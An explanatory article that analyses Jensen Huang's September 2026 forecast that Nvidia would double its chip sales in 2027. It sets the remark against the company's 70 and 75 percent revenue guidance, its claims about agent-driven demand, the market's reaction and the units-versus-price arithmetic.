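# Jensen Huang's September 2026 forecast that Nvidia will sell twice as many chips in 2027

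## What Huang said in Scotland and what the words mean

Jensen Huang is a co-founder and the chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI processors. On 17 September 2026, at a meeting on AI convened by King Charles III in Scotland, he said he expects Nvidia to sell twice as many chips in 2027 as in 2026. Three weeks earlier, the company had given investors a formal forecast of about 70 percent revenue growth for its next fiscal year. The two forecasts cover nearly the same months, but Huang was talking about the number of chips sold, not revenue. Commentators disagree about whether Nvidia can get that many chips made and whether its customers can pay for them.

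### Nvidia and its customers

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw the images in video games, which takes a very large number of small, similar calculations that a chip can do at the same time. Training and running an AI model takes much the same kind of work, mostly multiplying big tables of numbers. GPUs therefore became what McKenna called "the chips at the heart of the AI boom" in *Nvidia CEO waves off Blackwell production concerns; CFO says demand is ‘staggering’* (2024).

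The AI versions go into data centres, the warehouse-sized buildings full of computers that run services over the internet. They sell for tens of thousands of dollars each and brought in most of Nvidia's $130.5 billion of sales in the fiscal year to January 2025, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia CEO Huang says chipmaker well positioned for shift in AI*, a Reuters story from March 2025. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to 26 July 2026 was $96.2 billion (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang expects to sell twice as many chips next year*), almost three-quarters of that full-year total. Data-centre revenue had grown 117 percent in a year (Kelly, 2026, *‘Now, compute is revenue’*).

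Nvidia designs its data-centre chips to work together as a family, which it calls a platform. The Blackwell platform has been on sale since late 2024, and its successor, Vera Rubin, began shipping in 2026. A platform contains much more than GPUs. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong* (2026) reports Huang saying in January that six new chips for Vera Rubin were back from the manufacturers. By March the platform had seven chips and five designs of rack (the cabinets that hold the equipment), according to Yicai Global (2026). "Chip" is therefore an ambiguous unit, since a customer who buys one Vera Rubin system is buying several kinds at once.

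The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the few cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, that build data centres on the largest scale. Their spending on Nvidia's chips counts as capital spending, which is money spent on assets a company expects to use for years. Fortune (2026) reported in July that hyperscalers now commit hundreds of billions of dollars a year to capital spending and also borrow to fund it, because the cash from their operations is no longer enough. *Nvidia Expects Chip Sales to Double in 2027* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business alone is adding 2 million Nvidia GPUs through fiscal 2029.

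Neoclouds are smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, whose main business is renting out AI chips. Another source of demand is the AI laboratories, which make the models. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August that demand from the labs would account for about a quarter of the company's business next year, Fortune (2026) reported. These groups overlap, because a lab may rent its chips from a hyperscaler or a neocloud. Governments also buy chips, and the European Union is planning up to seven AI "gigafactories". Constantin cites a European Commission figure of around 100,000 chips for each.

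Nearly everyone who builds AI data centres buys from Nvidia, so its sales are a rough gauge of the whole build-out. Its chips run OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, as Axios noted in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), and a company that wants to train a bigger model or serve more users must first get more processors. Those sales don't include the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, and Nvidia books a sale when it delivers the hardware, which may be months before the building is connected to power. Still, no other company's order book covers so much of the industry, which is why a passing comment about next year's volumes made news in Korea, Thailand and Hungary within a day.

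### The remark

The meeting took place at Dumfries House, in Cumnock. Scripps News' *The king and AI* (2026) reports that people from AI companies and government came to discuss how to develop and deploy AI in ways that benefit society. An advance account, *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (Stan, 2026), described it as a private gathering of about 30 AI leaders. The king warned them of "existential dangers", according to CNA's *King Charles warns AI leaders of 'existential dangers'* (2026). On the same subject, Huang said that developers should hold back any system that is not yet safe, according to *Nvidia CEO draws line on AI safety after alarming incidents* (Betz, 2026). *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said lawmakers should regulate AI products and not treat AI like social media.

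Bloomberg carried the sales forecast first. In Constantin's summary of the Bloomberg report, Huang told reporters that he expects to sell twice as many chips in the coming year, and he attributed this to AI spreading across industries. CNBC, the American business channel, had a longer quotation, which Herald Economy's *젠슨 황 “엔비디아, 내년 칩 판매량 올해보다 2배 예상* (2026) printed in Korean. Translated back into English, it says that he expects Nvidia to sell twice as many chips next year as this year, because AI contributes so much to so many industries and economies, and because people in almost every country where Nvidia does business want to invest in AI. Since the quotation has been translated twice, its general meaning is more reliable than its exact wording.

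Accounts differ about whom Huang was talking to. Duprey writes that he was speaking to "an audience" at the gathering, and Betz that he addressed the assembled leaders, at least on safety. Bloomberg and CNBC both say he was talking to reporters, and CNBC places the conversation before the meeting began. They are probably right, because the caption of a Reuters photograph in Herald Economy describes Huang giving an interview to a pool of journalists ahead of the king's meeting. If so, his exact wording deserves somewhat less weight, since people choose their words less carefully in an interview than in a prepared speech.

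The accounts also differ on his reasons, but only because the shorter ones leave one out. All of them mention the spread of AI through industry. Herald Economy and a Thai report, RYT9's *Nvidia คาดยอดขายชิปพุ่งเท่าตัวปีหน้า รับการลงทุน AI ทั่วโลก* (2026), also mention rising investment. The Korean and Thai articles share so many background details that they probably draw on the same CNBC story, so they likely amount to one source. But that source includes a direct quotation, and nothing in the shorter paraphrases contradicts it.

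Both reasons concern demand, not whether Nvidia's suppliers can make twice as many chips, which was the limit the company had pointed to in August. A wish to invest, even in almost every country, is also much weaker evidence of demand than a signed order. Huang may well have had signed orders in mind, but he didn't cite any to the reporters.

Huang also didn't specify which chips he was counting. Besides GPUs, Nvidia makes central processors, chips for network switches and optical links, laptop chips, the Jetson line for robots and cars, and the chip inside Nintendo's Switch 2 games console. RYT9 lists these products and adds that Nvidia doesn't disclose how many chips it sells in all. The closest public baseline is Huang's statement in October 2025 that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs over four quarters. HWSW's Hungarian report *Bárki bármitől is fél, az Nvidia nem fog lassítani*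 applies the doubling to AI processors for data centres. That is the natural reading, because Huang's reasons were all about AI and data centres bring in most of Nvidia's money. It is still an inference, and nobody outside the company can check the doubling because Nvidia doesn't publish the number.

### Which year he meant

The reports word "next year" differently. Constantin writes "the coming year". Sina's *英伟达CEO黄仁勋：明年芯片销量有望翻倍 AI算力需求持续爆发* (2026) uses the Chinese for "next year" in the headline and the Chinese for "the coming year" in the text. Duprey specifies 2027 compared with 2026.

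Read literally, the coming year would run from September 2026 to September 2027, and more than three months of it would overlap with the "this year" Huang was comparing it with. Hardly anyone would measure growth that way. In the CNBC quotation, Huang compares next year with this year, and the simplest reading is Duprey's, which uses calendar years.

Nvidia's financial year ends in late January and is numbered for the year in which it ends, so it starts about eleven months before the calendar year of the same number. Fiscal 2027 is mostly 2026, and fiscal 2028 covers nearly all of calendar 2027. The table compares the periods and shows what Nvidia had reported or forecast by the day of the meeting.

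| Period | Months it covers, roughly | What Nvidia or Huang had said by 17 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of fiscal 2027 | May to July 2026 | Revenue of $96.2 billion |
| Third quarter of fiscal 2027 | August to October 2026 | Forecast revenue of $108 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 | February 2027 to January 2028 | Forecast revenue growth of about 70 percent over fiscal 2027 |
| Calendar 2027 | January to December 2027 | Huang's remark: twice as many chips as in 2026 |

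The 70 percent is the number that people most often attach to the wrong year. Nvidia gave it for "next fiscal year", as Global News reported at the time. Herald Economy is more exact and has it as the year ending in January 2028, with revenue of about $673 billion. (Dividing by 1.7 gives a little under $400 billion for fiscal 2027, the year in progress when Huang spoke.)

The slip makes Huang seem to predict that growth would speed up, from 70 percent this year to 100 percent next year. The 70 percent is the formal forecast for revenue growth in fiscal 2028, which covers almost exactly the same twelve months as his doubling of chips. That would be a slowdown, since revenue in the latest quarter was up 105.8 percent from a year before, by Duprey's figures. Anyone who accepts both forecasts has to explain how twice as many chips could bring in only 70 percent more revenue.

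### A remark is not guidance

Guidance is a company's formal forecast of its own results. A company usually issues it with its quarterly figures and specifies a measure and a period, so that investors can later compare the outcome with the forecast. Stock analysts build their own estimates around it. Nvidia's guidance of 26 August fit this description because it forecast revenue, which accountants define and auditors check, for a fiscal year with known start and end dates. The company also named a shortage of memory components as the main limit on that revenue, and Kress said that revenue could double if supply were no obstacle.

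In Scotland, Huang gave no number of chips for either year and didn't say what counted as a chip. The public may therefore never find out if Nvidia's chip sales rise by 60 percent instead of 100, though it will know by early 2028 if revenue for fiscal 2028 comes in well below guidance.

The comment is still informative, because Huang sees orders and supply contracts that outsiders don't. Investors took some notice, and the shares were up about 2 percent that morning. Duprey treats the comment as confirmation of what management told investors in August, and it does resemble Kress's remark that revenue could double. But Kress attached a condition about supply, while the surviving wording of Huang's comment in Scotland includes no condition and refers to chips rather than revenue.

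## Nvidia's case that demand is doubling

Huang's comment in Scotland summarized an argument that he and Kress had made at length three weeks earlier. They made it on 26 August during Nvidia's quarterly earnings call, where executives present results and take questions from stock analysts. According to FactSet's transcript, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress announced the 70 percent forecast on the call and described it as "a supply-constrained outlook". She meant that she expected customers to want more than Nvidia could deliver.

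Nvidia had never before forecast its revenue growth a full year ahead, and analysts had expected much less. Gerut (2026) reported in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* that analysts' published forecasts averaged 44 percent growth, to about $570 billion. She calculated that Nvidia's figure implied $690 billion to $700 billion. The difference was larger than Nvidia's revenue for the quarter it had just reported.

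### A forecast of deliveries

Nvidia's argument starts with its customers' forecasts, which Kress said "point to our growth doubling next year". The claim is that customers want to buy about twice as much in fiscal 2028 as in fiscal 2027. Taken literally, Kress's words would mean growth of about 200 percent, because revenue was already growing at about 100 percent a year, but three analysts on the call asked about 100 percent growth in demand and neither executive corrected them.

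"Our supply allows us to confidently deliver 70%," Huang said, adding that the whole supply chain was running at full capacity. Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until the end of fiscal 2028. The 70 percent figure is therefore a forecast of what Nvidia can deliver, which is less than customers want. Hsiao (2026) also wrote in *Nvidia caps its own growth at 70%* that the number "is not a demand forecast".

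Nvidia's guidance is more reliable than an ordinary sales forecast because it is limited by supply rather than demand. Suppose Nvidia sells 100 units of computing in fiscal 2027, customers want 200 the year after, and Nvidia can supply 170. Customers could then cut their plans by 15 percent and Nvidia would still sell everything it could supply. Huang also said that Nvidia had secured slightly more supply than it needed for 70 percent growth.

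Nvidia has offered less evidence for the 100 percent figure. When Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, asked what the forecast would be without the constraint, Huang answered only that it would be "a lot higher" and that Nvidia had grown 100 percent this year. The figure therefore comes from Kress's statement about customers' forecasts, and outsiders can't see those forecasts.

Huang gave two reasons for publishing a forecast a year ahead. Customers now have to secure land, electricity and buildings two or three years before they install any chips, so Nvidia learns of their plans earlier than it used to. He also wanted customers, shareholders and suppliers to work from the same figures, because all of them were committing large sums. He said he had told suppliers exactly what he was telling analysts about next year's needs. Sharing the same forecast is a sensible way to coordinate an industry,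 but it also gives Nvidia an interest in a high estimate of demand, since suppliers will build more capacity if they believe it.

Huang also said that outsiders had underestimated demand because most people look only at the hyperscalers, whose budgets are public and which make up about half of Nvidia's data-centre business. The other half, made up of neoclouds, governments, start-ups and ordinary companies, brought in $40 billion in the quarter, up 138 percent from a year before. In Nvidia's results announcement that day, Huang said that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout", whereas now several leading labs were expanding at once, alongside new start-ups and a growing supply of open models, which anyone can download and run.

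### Why agents would need so many chips

Huang attributes the growth in demand both to wider adoption and to people handing work to agents, which increases the computing needed for each use of AI. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task with many steps, such as fixing a piece of software, with little supervision. Answering a simple question in a chatbot may take a single run of the model, but an agent needs another run each time it makes a plan, uses a tool such as a web browser, reads the result or decides what to do next.

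Huang said an agent needs "probably 15 to 100 times" as much computing as a human user, "depending on the type of problem". The models have also grown, so each run takes more computing. Agents can also keep running after people go home. Nvidia has roughly 40,000 employees, and Huang expects it to have 400,000 or 4 million agents running continuously in the background in future, though he gave no date.

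With a multiplier that large, a small shift to agents could double demand. If everyone used AI by asking one question at a time, and 7 percent of them switched to agents that need 15 times as much computing, the total would roughly double. If agents needed 100 times as much, a switch by 1 percent would be enough. But the range is too wide to use for predicting whether demand will grow by 50 percent next year or by 500 percent.

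On the August call, Huang cited no measurements for the 15-to-100 range. He gave a sound but limited account of the mechanism and said he believed that most AI use had become agentic within the past month. Kress gave more data on the next earnings call, on 17 November. 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese financial site's abridged translation of that call, reports her saying that agents now accounted for about 80 percent of all tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. She also said that weekly token use on OpenRouter had risen 35-fold in a year and 3.5-fold in the last three months.

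OpenRouter lets developers send requests to many companies' models. It is separate from Nvidia, so its count is closer to outside evidence than Huang's estimate. But it covers an unusual part of the market. Kress mentioned it while discussing open models, and its count excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Google. Its 35-fold growth therefore can't be used to measure growth in AI use generally.

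Growth in tokens also doesn't bring equal growth in chip sales. Nvidia's revenue roughly doubled over the year in which OpenRouter's traffic grew 35-fold. One reason is that newer hardware produces far more tokens. Kress said in August that Vera Rubin processes 30 times as much per megawatt of electricity as the best version of Blackwell. If customers saw anything like that gain in practice, they could handle much of the extra work that agents create without a matching increase in chips.

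Nvidia answers that cheaper tokens lead people to use more of them. Kress said in November that token prices had fallen by almost 60 percent since May and that this had sped up both token use and the demand for computing. That may well be right, but demand for chips will double only if use grows much faster than efficiency, and the 15-to-100 range covers only one of the two.

If tokens are a fair measure of computing and Huang's range is right, the 80 percent figure means that agents do most of the computing while making up only 4 to 21 percent of uses. Doubling total computing from here would require between 5 and 36 percent of the remaining one-question uses to move to agents. That could happen within a year, especially near the top of Huang's range, where about 5 percent would be enough. It would be much harder near the bottom, where about 36 percent would have to move, compared with 7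 percent at the start.

Rental prices are better evidence that computing power is scarce. According to 东方财富网, Kress said that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, were paying up to twice the original price. Rents for the B300, a Blackwell chip, had risen more than 60 percent since its launch. Old hardware normally gets cheaper when something better arrives, so rising rents for old GPUs suggest that users can't get enough new ones. This fits Kress's statement that cloud companies were running all their Nvidia hardware at full capacity.

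Nvidia picked those examples, and "up to twice" describes the best renewal, not the typical one. More importantly, rents reflect current conditions. They are evidence that demand exceeds supply, which is enough to support the 70 percent guidance, but not that demand will double by fiscal 2028.

Customers also seem to want what the chips produce. Kress said that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $81 billion by the end of October. Meta's agent, Muse, passed 10 million installations in the United States and Canada within six weeks. Sales like Anthropic's matter to Nvidia's case because Huang argued on the August call, in part, that AI does useful work and that the companies running it profit on each token, so they earn more if they have more chips.

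### From 70 to 75 percent

Kress raised the fiscal 2028 forecast to about 75 percent on the 17 November call, which she ran as interim chief executive because Huang had resigned five days earlier. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that one of investors' main questions before the call was whether Nvidia would drop the 70 percent forecast.

EconoTimes's *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that management attributed the increase to rising demand and more support from suppliers. 每经网's *英伟达临时CEO称AI需求旺盛，预计将持续至2028年* (2026) adds that customers were still asking Nvidia for more chips and that Kress expected this demand to last into fiscal 2028. By Nvidia's own logic, though, most of the increase must have come from the added supply. If supply already limits sales, extra demand can lengthen the queue or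 let Nvidia charge more, but it can't increase deliveries.

Kress also described the forecast in broader terms than in August. According to 东方财富网, she said it took account of whether data centres would be ready, how strong and lasting final demand was, and whether customers could raise the money. Customers without a finished building or a loan can't take delivery, so parts aren't the only limit on the 75 percent, even if they remain the main one.

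Customers appear able to absorb deliveries faster. In *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, Kerravala (2026) reports that hyperscalers needed only about a month to get Vera Rubin systems into production use, whereas Grace Blackwell had taken them twice as long. He also notes that Kress said Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade, well beyond the year she was forecasting.

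Both percentages compare fiscal 2028 with fiscal 2027, but the estimate for fiscal 2027 rose between August, when that year was only half over, and November. By then Nvidia had reported third-quarter revenue of $115.8 billion, against its forecast of $108 billion, and it expected $130 billion in the fourth quarter. Adding the second quarter's $96.2 billion and roughly $82 billion for the first (estimated from the growth rate Kress gave for data-centre revenue) gives about $425 billion for fiscal 2027.

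| Date | Growth forecast for fiscal 2028 | Fiscal 2027 revenue it starts from | Fiscal 2028 revenue it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 26 August | 44 percent (analysts' consensus) | About $396 billion | About $570 billion |
| 26 August | About 70 percent | $406–412 billion | $690–700 billion |
| 17 November | About 75 percent | About $425 billion | About $740 billion |
| 1 December | About 75 percent, reaffirmed | About $425 billion | About $740 billion |

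Herald Economy's lower figure of $673 billion for the August forecast equals the analysts' older estimate for fiscal 2027 plus 70 percent.

Oreskovic (2026), in *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*, described the November change as an increase of "tens of billions of dollars" in the sales target. The increase is almost $50 billion, based on the numbers in the table. A little more than half comes from the higher starting point, and the rest from the five extra percentage points.

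The starting year, fiscal 2027, also has 53 weeks because its fourth quarter includes an extra one. If fiscal 2028 has the usual 52 weeks, 75 percent growth in annual revenue would be about 78 percent growth in revenue per week, which makes Nvidia's forecast a little more ambitious than it looks.

At a UBS technology conference on 1 December, after the board had reinstated Huang, Kress repeated the forecast of 75 percent revenue growth in fiscal 2028. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026) quotes her as saying "Everything is completely still intact" and reports her saying that demand still exceeded supply despite new American export controls. 新浪网's *英伟达CFO：没有证据表明AI开支正在见顶* (2026) reports that she knew of no data showing that hyperscalers' AI spending would peak in 2027 or 2028.

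Investors learned from the reaffirmation that two weeks of upheaval hadn't changed Nvidia's plans, but it added little to the evidence on demand. The hyperscalers had told Nvidia that their own demand exceeded supply, much as they had in August.

### How firm the demand is

Kress spoke in August of "forecasts", which are not orders. She did say that every major hyperscaler had placed purchase orders for Vera Rubin, but she didn't give amounts or say whether customers could cancel. Amazon's plan for 2 million more GPUs is more specific, though it covers about two years. Nvidia has made binding commitments to its own suppliers, so it carries much of the risk if customers change their minds.

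The best sign that the forecasts are firm is the cloud industry's backlog, the value of services that customers have contracted for but not yet received. Kress said in November that it had risen from about $2 trillion to $2.5 trillion in roughly three months. Cloud companies with signed contracts have good reason to buy chips. But EconoTimes' *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* (2026) points out that this backlog is separate from Nvidia's own forecast. It isn't a list of orders for Nvidia's chips, and it doesn't show how much of the spending will fall in fiscal 2028.

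Nvidia may also be counting some demand twice. Kress said that part of the growth outside the hyperscalers came from hyperscalers themselves, which rent capacity from neoclouds to supplement what they build. If a hyperscaler needs 50,000 GPUs, both it and a neocloud hoping for its business could include them in their forecasts. If an AI lab is negotiating with three cloud companies, all three could include its demand. Nvidia talks to the labs as well as the clouds, so it may be able to spot some of the overlap. Neither executive said on the August call whether the predicted doubling excludes this overlap.

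Customers also have a reason to exaggerate their needs during a shortage, a practice supply-chain specialists call shortage gaming. If customers ask for 200 units and Nvidia can supply 170, each can expect to receive about 85 percent of its request, so a buyer that needs 100 units has a reason to ask for 118. If every buyer did this, forecasts that pointed to a doubling would reflect real growth of only 70 percent, and the entire gap between demand and supply would come from exaggeration. Nvidia gave its customers this incentive when it announced that supply would fall short until early 2028.

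In that example, Nvidia could still meet its guidance, because real demand would match what it can deliver. But demand would not be doubling, and Nvidia could not expect to sell much more if its suppliers caught up. Nvidia also has less margin for error than it did in August. At 75 percent growth, customers who had forecast a doubling could cut their plans by 12.5 percent before Nvidia ran short of buyers, compared with 15 percent then.

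Nvidia has a partial defence against padded orders. According to 东方财富网, it charges customers the same prices and considers whether a customer's site is ready and its funding is in place when deciding who gets chips first. A customer that lacks either gains little by inflating its order. These checks are less effective against a customer that has both and asks for its 2028 chips a few months early.

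## How shareholders and commentators received the forecast

Nvidia's shares rose about 2.5 percent on the day Huang spoke in Scotland, but chip shares as a whole rose more. Investors had reacted far more strongly to the August forecast. By mid-September analysts had raised their estimates to match the 70 percent growth in that forecast, but they did not project a doubling.

### The share price on 17 September

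Duprey reported that Nvidia's shares were up 2 percent at $219 in late-morning trading, below their 52-week high of $236. *纳指涨超430点！资金回流半导体板块，芯片股大幅反弹，金银收涨* (楚楚, 2026) reported that they closed up 2.54 percent. Some coverage, such as the German article *Nvidia-Aktie* (2026), described the shares as reacting to Huang's forecast.

Interest rates are a better explanation. The US Federal Reserve had just raised rates for the first time in more than three years, and shares had a mediocre day. On the 17th, oil prices and bond yields fell, and the whole market recovered. trend.at's *US-Börsen gehen mit Zuwächsen aus dem Donnerstagshandel* (2026) attributes the recovery to the oil price, while Venema's *Stocks Soar as Fed Uncertainty Fades* (2026) attributes it to easing bond yields and surging technology shares. Lower yields especially help fast-growing companies, because much of their value lies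 in profits that are years away, which investors discount less when bonds pay less. 楚楚 reports that Robert Pavlik, a portfolio manager at Dakota Wealth, said investors were buying back small amounts of the shares they had sold in expectation of the rate rise.

Most of the gain also came early. Nvidia was already up 1.85 percent about 18 minutes after trading opened in New York, according to 金融界's *美股三大指数集体高开 多只AI硬件股票涨超3%* (2026). Betz reported Huang's comments almost an hour later. Investors could still have reacted early, because Scotland is five hours ahead of New York and Bloomberg may have carried the comment before the opening. But if they had learned something important about Nvidia, its shares should have risen more than those of other chip companies, and they rose less. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, gained 6.36 percent.

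The August forecast had a much clearer effect. Gerut reported that Nvidia's shares rose more than 4 percent in after-hours trading, when few investors are active. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks climb after strong Nvidia earnings* (2026) reported that they closed the next day, 27 August, up 8.74 percent, even though ten of the eleven sectors in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell. The table compares the two days, and its chip-index figure for August comes from 정's *엔비디아 호실적에 뉴욕증시 일제히 상승…나스닥 1.57%↑* (2026).

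| Change on the day | 27 August, after the 70 percent forecast | 17 September, after Huang's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | +8.74 percent | +2.54 percent |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | +2.33 percent | +3.14 percent |
| Nvidia compared with the index | 6.4 points better | 0.6 points worse |
| S&P 500 | +0.72 percent | +1.14 percent |

Part of August's gain came from Nvidia beating expectations for the quarter and raising them for the next one. But Melissa Otto, who heads Visible Alpha research at S&P Global, told Gerut that the 70 percent in the year-ahead forecast was what "wowed the market".

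The simplest reason for the weaker response in September is that Huang said little that investors didn't already know. In August, Kress had described both a doubling of demand and a shortage that would keep Nvidia from meeting it, so more evidence of demand gave investors no reason to expect higher revenue in fiscal 2028.

Nvidia's shares had also lost roughly two-thirds of their August gain before Huang spoke. That gain added $442 billion to the company's market value, according to 凤凰网's *美股收盘：英伟达暴涨近9%点燃AI行情，沃什讲话接棒成市场焦点* (2026), which implies a total of about $5.5 trillion that evening. Duprey put it at $5.29 trillion on 17 September, with the shares already up 2 percent. Rising bond yields probably account for some of the loss, but the S&P 500 fell much less over the same three weeks.

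### What analysts changed

Analysts' estimates rose more than the share price and did not fall back. Duprey reports that the consensus estimate of Nvidia's fiscal 2028 earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares) rose 23 percent in ninety days, from $12.67 to $15.57. In the thirty days before Huang's comment, analysts raised their estimates 39 times and made no cuts.

The consensus for revenue in the same year was about $678 billion, up from about $570 billion before the August forecast. The $678 billion figure is 65 to 71 percent above fiscal 2027 revenue, depending on the estimate used for that year. A doubling would have meant about $800 billion. Analysts had known about Kress's comment on doubling for three weeks but still modeled only what Nvidia said it could deliver.

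Duprey published these figures on the day Huang spoke, so they can't show how analysts responded to him. They also don't amount to a rejection of his forecast, which was for the number of chips sold, not revenue.

Even optimistic analysts had expected growth well below 70 percent. 凤凰网 reports that Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley had expected 52 percent and responded to the forecast by predicting that Nvidia would keep exceeding the supposed limits on its growth. Most of the 39 revisions probably reflected the company's forecast more than independent judgement. Nvidia rarely forecasts a full year ahead, and when it does, an analyst with a much lower number needs a good reason to keep it. The agreement among analysts in September is therefore weak evidence that Nvidia was right.

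Shareholders were more cautious than analysts about what those profits were worth. At $219, a buyer paid about 14 times the earnings analysts expected for fiscal 2028. (Duprey's price-to-earnings ratio of 23 appears to use an earlier year's earnings.) Analysts' average target price was $329, about 21 times the same earnings. A multiple of 14 is low for a company that expects to grow by 70 percent, and high bond yields explain only part of it. Many shareholders must have doubted either that Nvidia would earn the $15.57 a share or that it could keep earning that much after that.

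### The case for believing it

The analysts and fund managers who gave reasons for optimism were responding to the August forecast, not to Huang's comment in Scotland. Their reasons support his comment to the extent that it depends on the same demand and supply as that forecast.

Shay Boloor, chief market strategist at Futurum Equities, made the best argument about demand. In Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B amid AI spending*, he said the forecast was more credible because demand was spreading beyond the hyperscalers to AI clouds, governments and industrial customers, which were growing faster. If one hyperscaler cut its budget, Nvidia would have other buyers waiting. But these groups overlap, so a downturn could hit several at once.

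John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, said of the memory shortage that Nvidia had probably approached memory makers early and secured long-term agreements with fixed prices. Gerut also quotes Otto's view that profit margins were holding up better than investors had expected. Nvidia forecast a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, of 74 percent for the third quarter, above the 72.6 percent consensus Otto used. But Global News cites a consensus of 74.77 percent, which would make the forecast slightly disappointing. The two outlets must have used different estimates, so comparing the forecast with the consensus is poor evidence for either view.

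Nvidia's strong third quarter and its higher forecast in November have since supported the optimists' view, though neither shows what customers will buy in late 2027.

Articles for amateur investors were often more confident than the analysts. Duprey wrote that Huang had "confirmed" that chip sales would double, although Huang had only stated an expectation for next year. Duprey also treated Nvidia's $279 billion of supply commitments as a sign that demand is locked in, but these are Nvidia's promises to its suppliers, not customer orders. The site advertised a list of the ten best stocks to buy alongside the article, and Nvidia wasn't on it. *Nvidia-Aktie* put the $329 target in its headline and asked whether the shares could reach it.

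### The case for doubting it

Constantin, writing for the technology site The Next Web, made the most direct criticism of Huang's remark on the day he made it. She pointed out that his number exceeded Nvidia's own forecast and that doubling shipments "means capacity that does not exist yet". She also noted that chips and revenue are different measures, which weakens the first objection.

Her point about capacity is harder to answer. The forecast depends on the factories that will be running in 2027, not those running in September 2026, but Huang didn't tell reporters where the additional chips would come from.

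Constantin's figures for Europe also show that plans to invest can be far from producing sales. The European Commission has budgeted about €30 billion in total for the planned gigafactories, but only about €1 billion of the public share is committed, roughly one day's revenue for Nvidia's data-centre business.

In August, James West of Melius Research said that "Powered land is now the binding constraint to AI", according to Xinhua. He meant sites with an electricity supply, and he thought the shortage of them was good news for power companies. If he is right, solving the memory shortage would not be enough for Nvidia.

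Other sceptics worry less about supply than about what happens when customers spend less. Lale Akoner, a market strategist at the trading platform eToro, saw no sign in Nvidia's August results that demand was drying up, but thought growth was becoming more expensive and more dependent on capital, 凤凰网 reports. Bill Birmingham, a managing director at Rex Financial, wrote in a note quoted by Gerut that Nvidia had been raising prices by about 15 percent to cover the cost of memory, which he considered dangerous while nobody knew what return its customers would earn on AI. He was also uneasy about Nvidia's guarantees for its partners.

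In late September, *Big Short-Investor* (2026) reported that Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, thought the AI bubble might burst sooner than expected. He was replacing short sales with put options. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less, and can lose a great deal if the price rises. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell at a fixed price until a certain date. The buyer can lose only what the option cost, but needs the price to fall before the option expires.

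The switch is consistent with a belief that the fall is near, but also with a fear that prices might rise sharply first, so it is weaker evidence of Burry's confidence than the headline suggests. Nvidia's shares did fall between October and December, but Huang resigned in the middle of that period, so the drop isn't good evidence that a bubble has burst.

### Huang's answer to talk of a bust

Huang had responded to the bubble argument in July, after several weeks of falling chip shares. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang denies the chip boom will go bust soon* (Ma, 2026) describes the interview, in which Axios co-founder Mike Allen asked him whether the chip industry was due for a bust. Huang said "no, not for a while". When Allen asked "so this time is different?", Huang agreed.

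Investors distrust those words because people used them to justify share prices in earlier bubbles, including the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. Ma calls them a red flag. But the claim could still be true, and Huang gave reasons for it. He said earlier chip cycles followed seasonal demand, whereas this boom came from a change in how computers work, and the world needed a new layer of infrastructure for it. He also argued that AI was already profitable for companies such as Anthropic.

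Huang accepted that the bubble would burst someday, when supply overtakes demand, but argued that shortages of chips, land, power and construction workers are useful because they will delay that day. This is plausible for shortages that nobody can fix quickly. But it fits poorly with his forecast for 2027, because doubling chip sales means removing some of those shortages.

Huang also estimated in July that the industry would have to become five to ten times larger over the next decade, which is growth of 17 to 26 percent a year. If it doubled in the first year, it would need to grow by 11 to 20 percent a year over the other nine. The comparison with his Nvidia forecast is loose, because he may have meant the whole chip industry, in which AI chips could grow much faster than the rest. Still, a shareholder could believe both forecasts and expect growth to slow sharply soon after 2027. That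 would help explain why investors paid only 14 times expected earnings.

The sceptics' best argument is that much of the evidence for the boom would look the same in a bubble. One would expect full order books, rising prices and suppliers working at full capacity just before customers cut back, as well as early in a long expansion. A better test would be whether the companies buying the chips earn enough from them to keep buying without borrowing more and more.

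Optimists and sceptics mostly agree that Nvidia could sell more chips today than it can deliver. They disagree about whether its suppliers can make twice as many, whether hyperscalers and more heavily indebted customers can keep paying for them, and how far outsiders can trust Nvidia's account of its business. They first need to know whether the number of chips sold can double while revenue rises by only 70 percent.

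## Whether twice the chips fits with 70 percent more revenue

Revenue is the number of chips sold multiplied by their average price, so growth in one year depends on both:

revenue growth factor = unit growth factor × average price factor

If Nvidia sells twice as many chips for 70 percent more revenue, the average price has to fall by 15 percent, because 1.70 ÷ 2 is 0.85. If the average price rises by 15 percent instead, the same revenue growth allows only about 48 percent more chips, because 1.70 ÷ 1.15 is about 1.48.

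| Revenue growth | Change in average price if chip sales double | Growth in chip sales if the average price rises 15 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | −15 percent | 48 percent |
| 75 percent | −12.5 percent | 52 percent |
| 100 percent | None | 74 percent |

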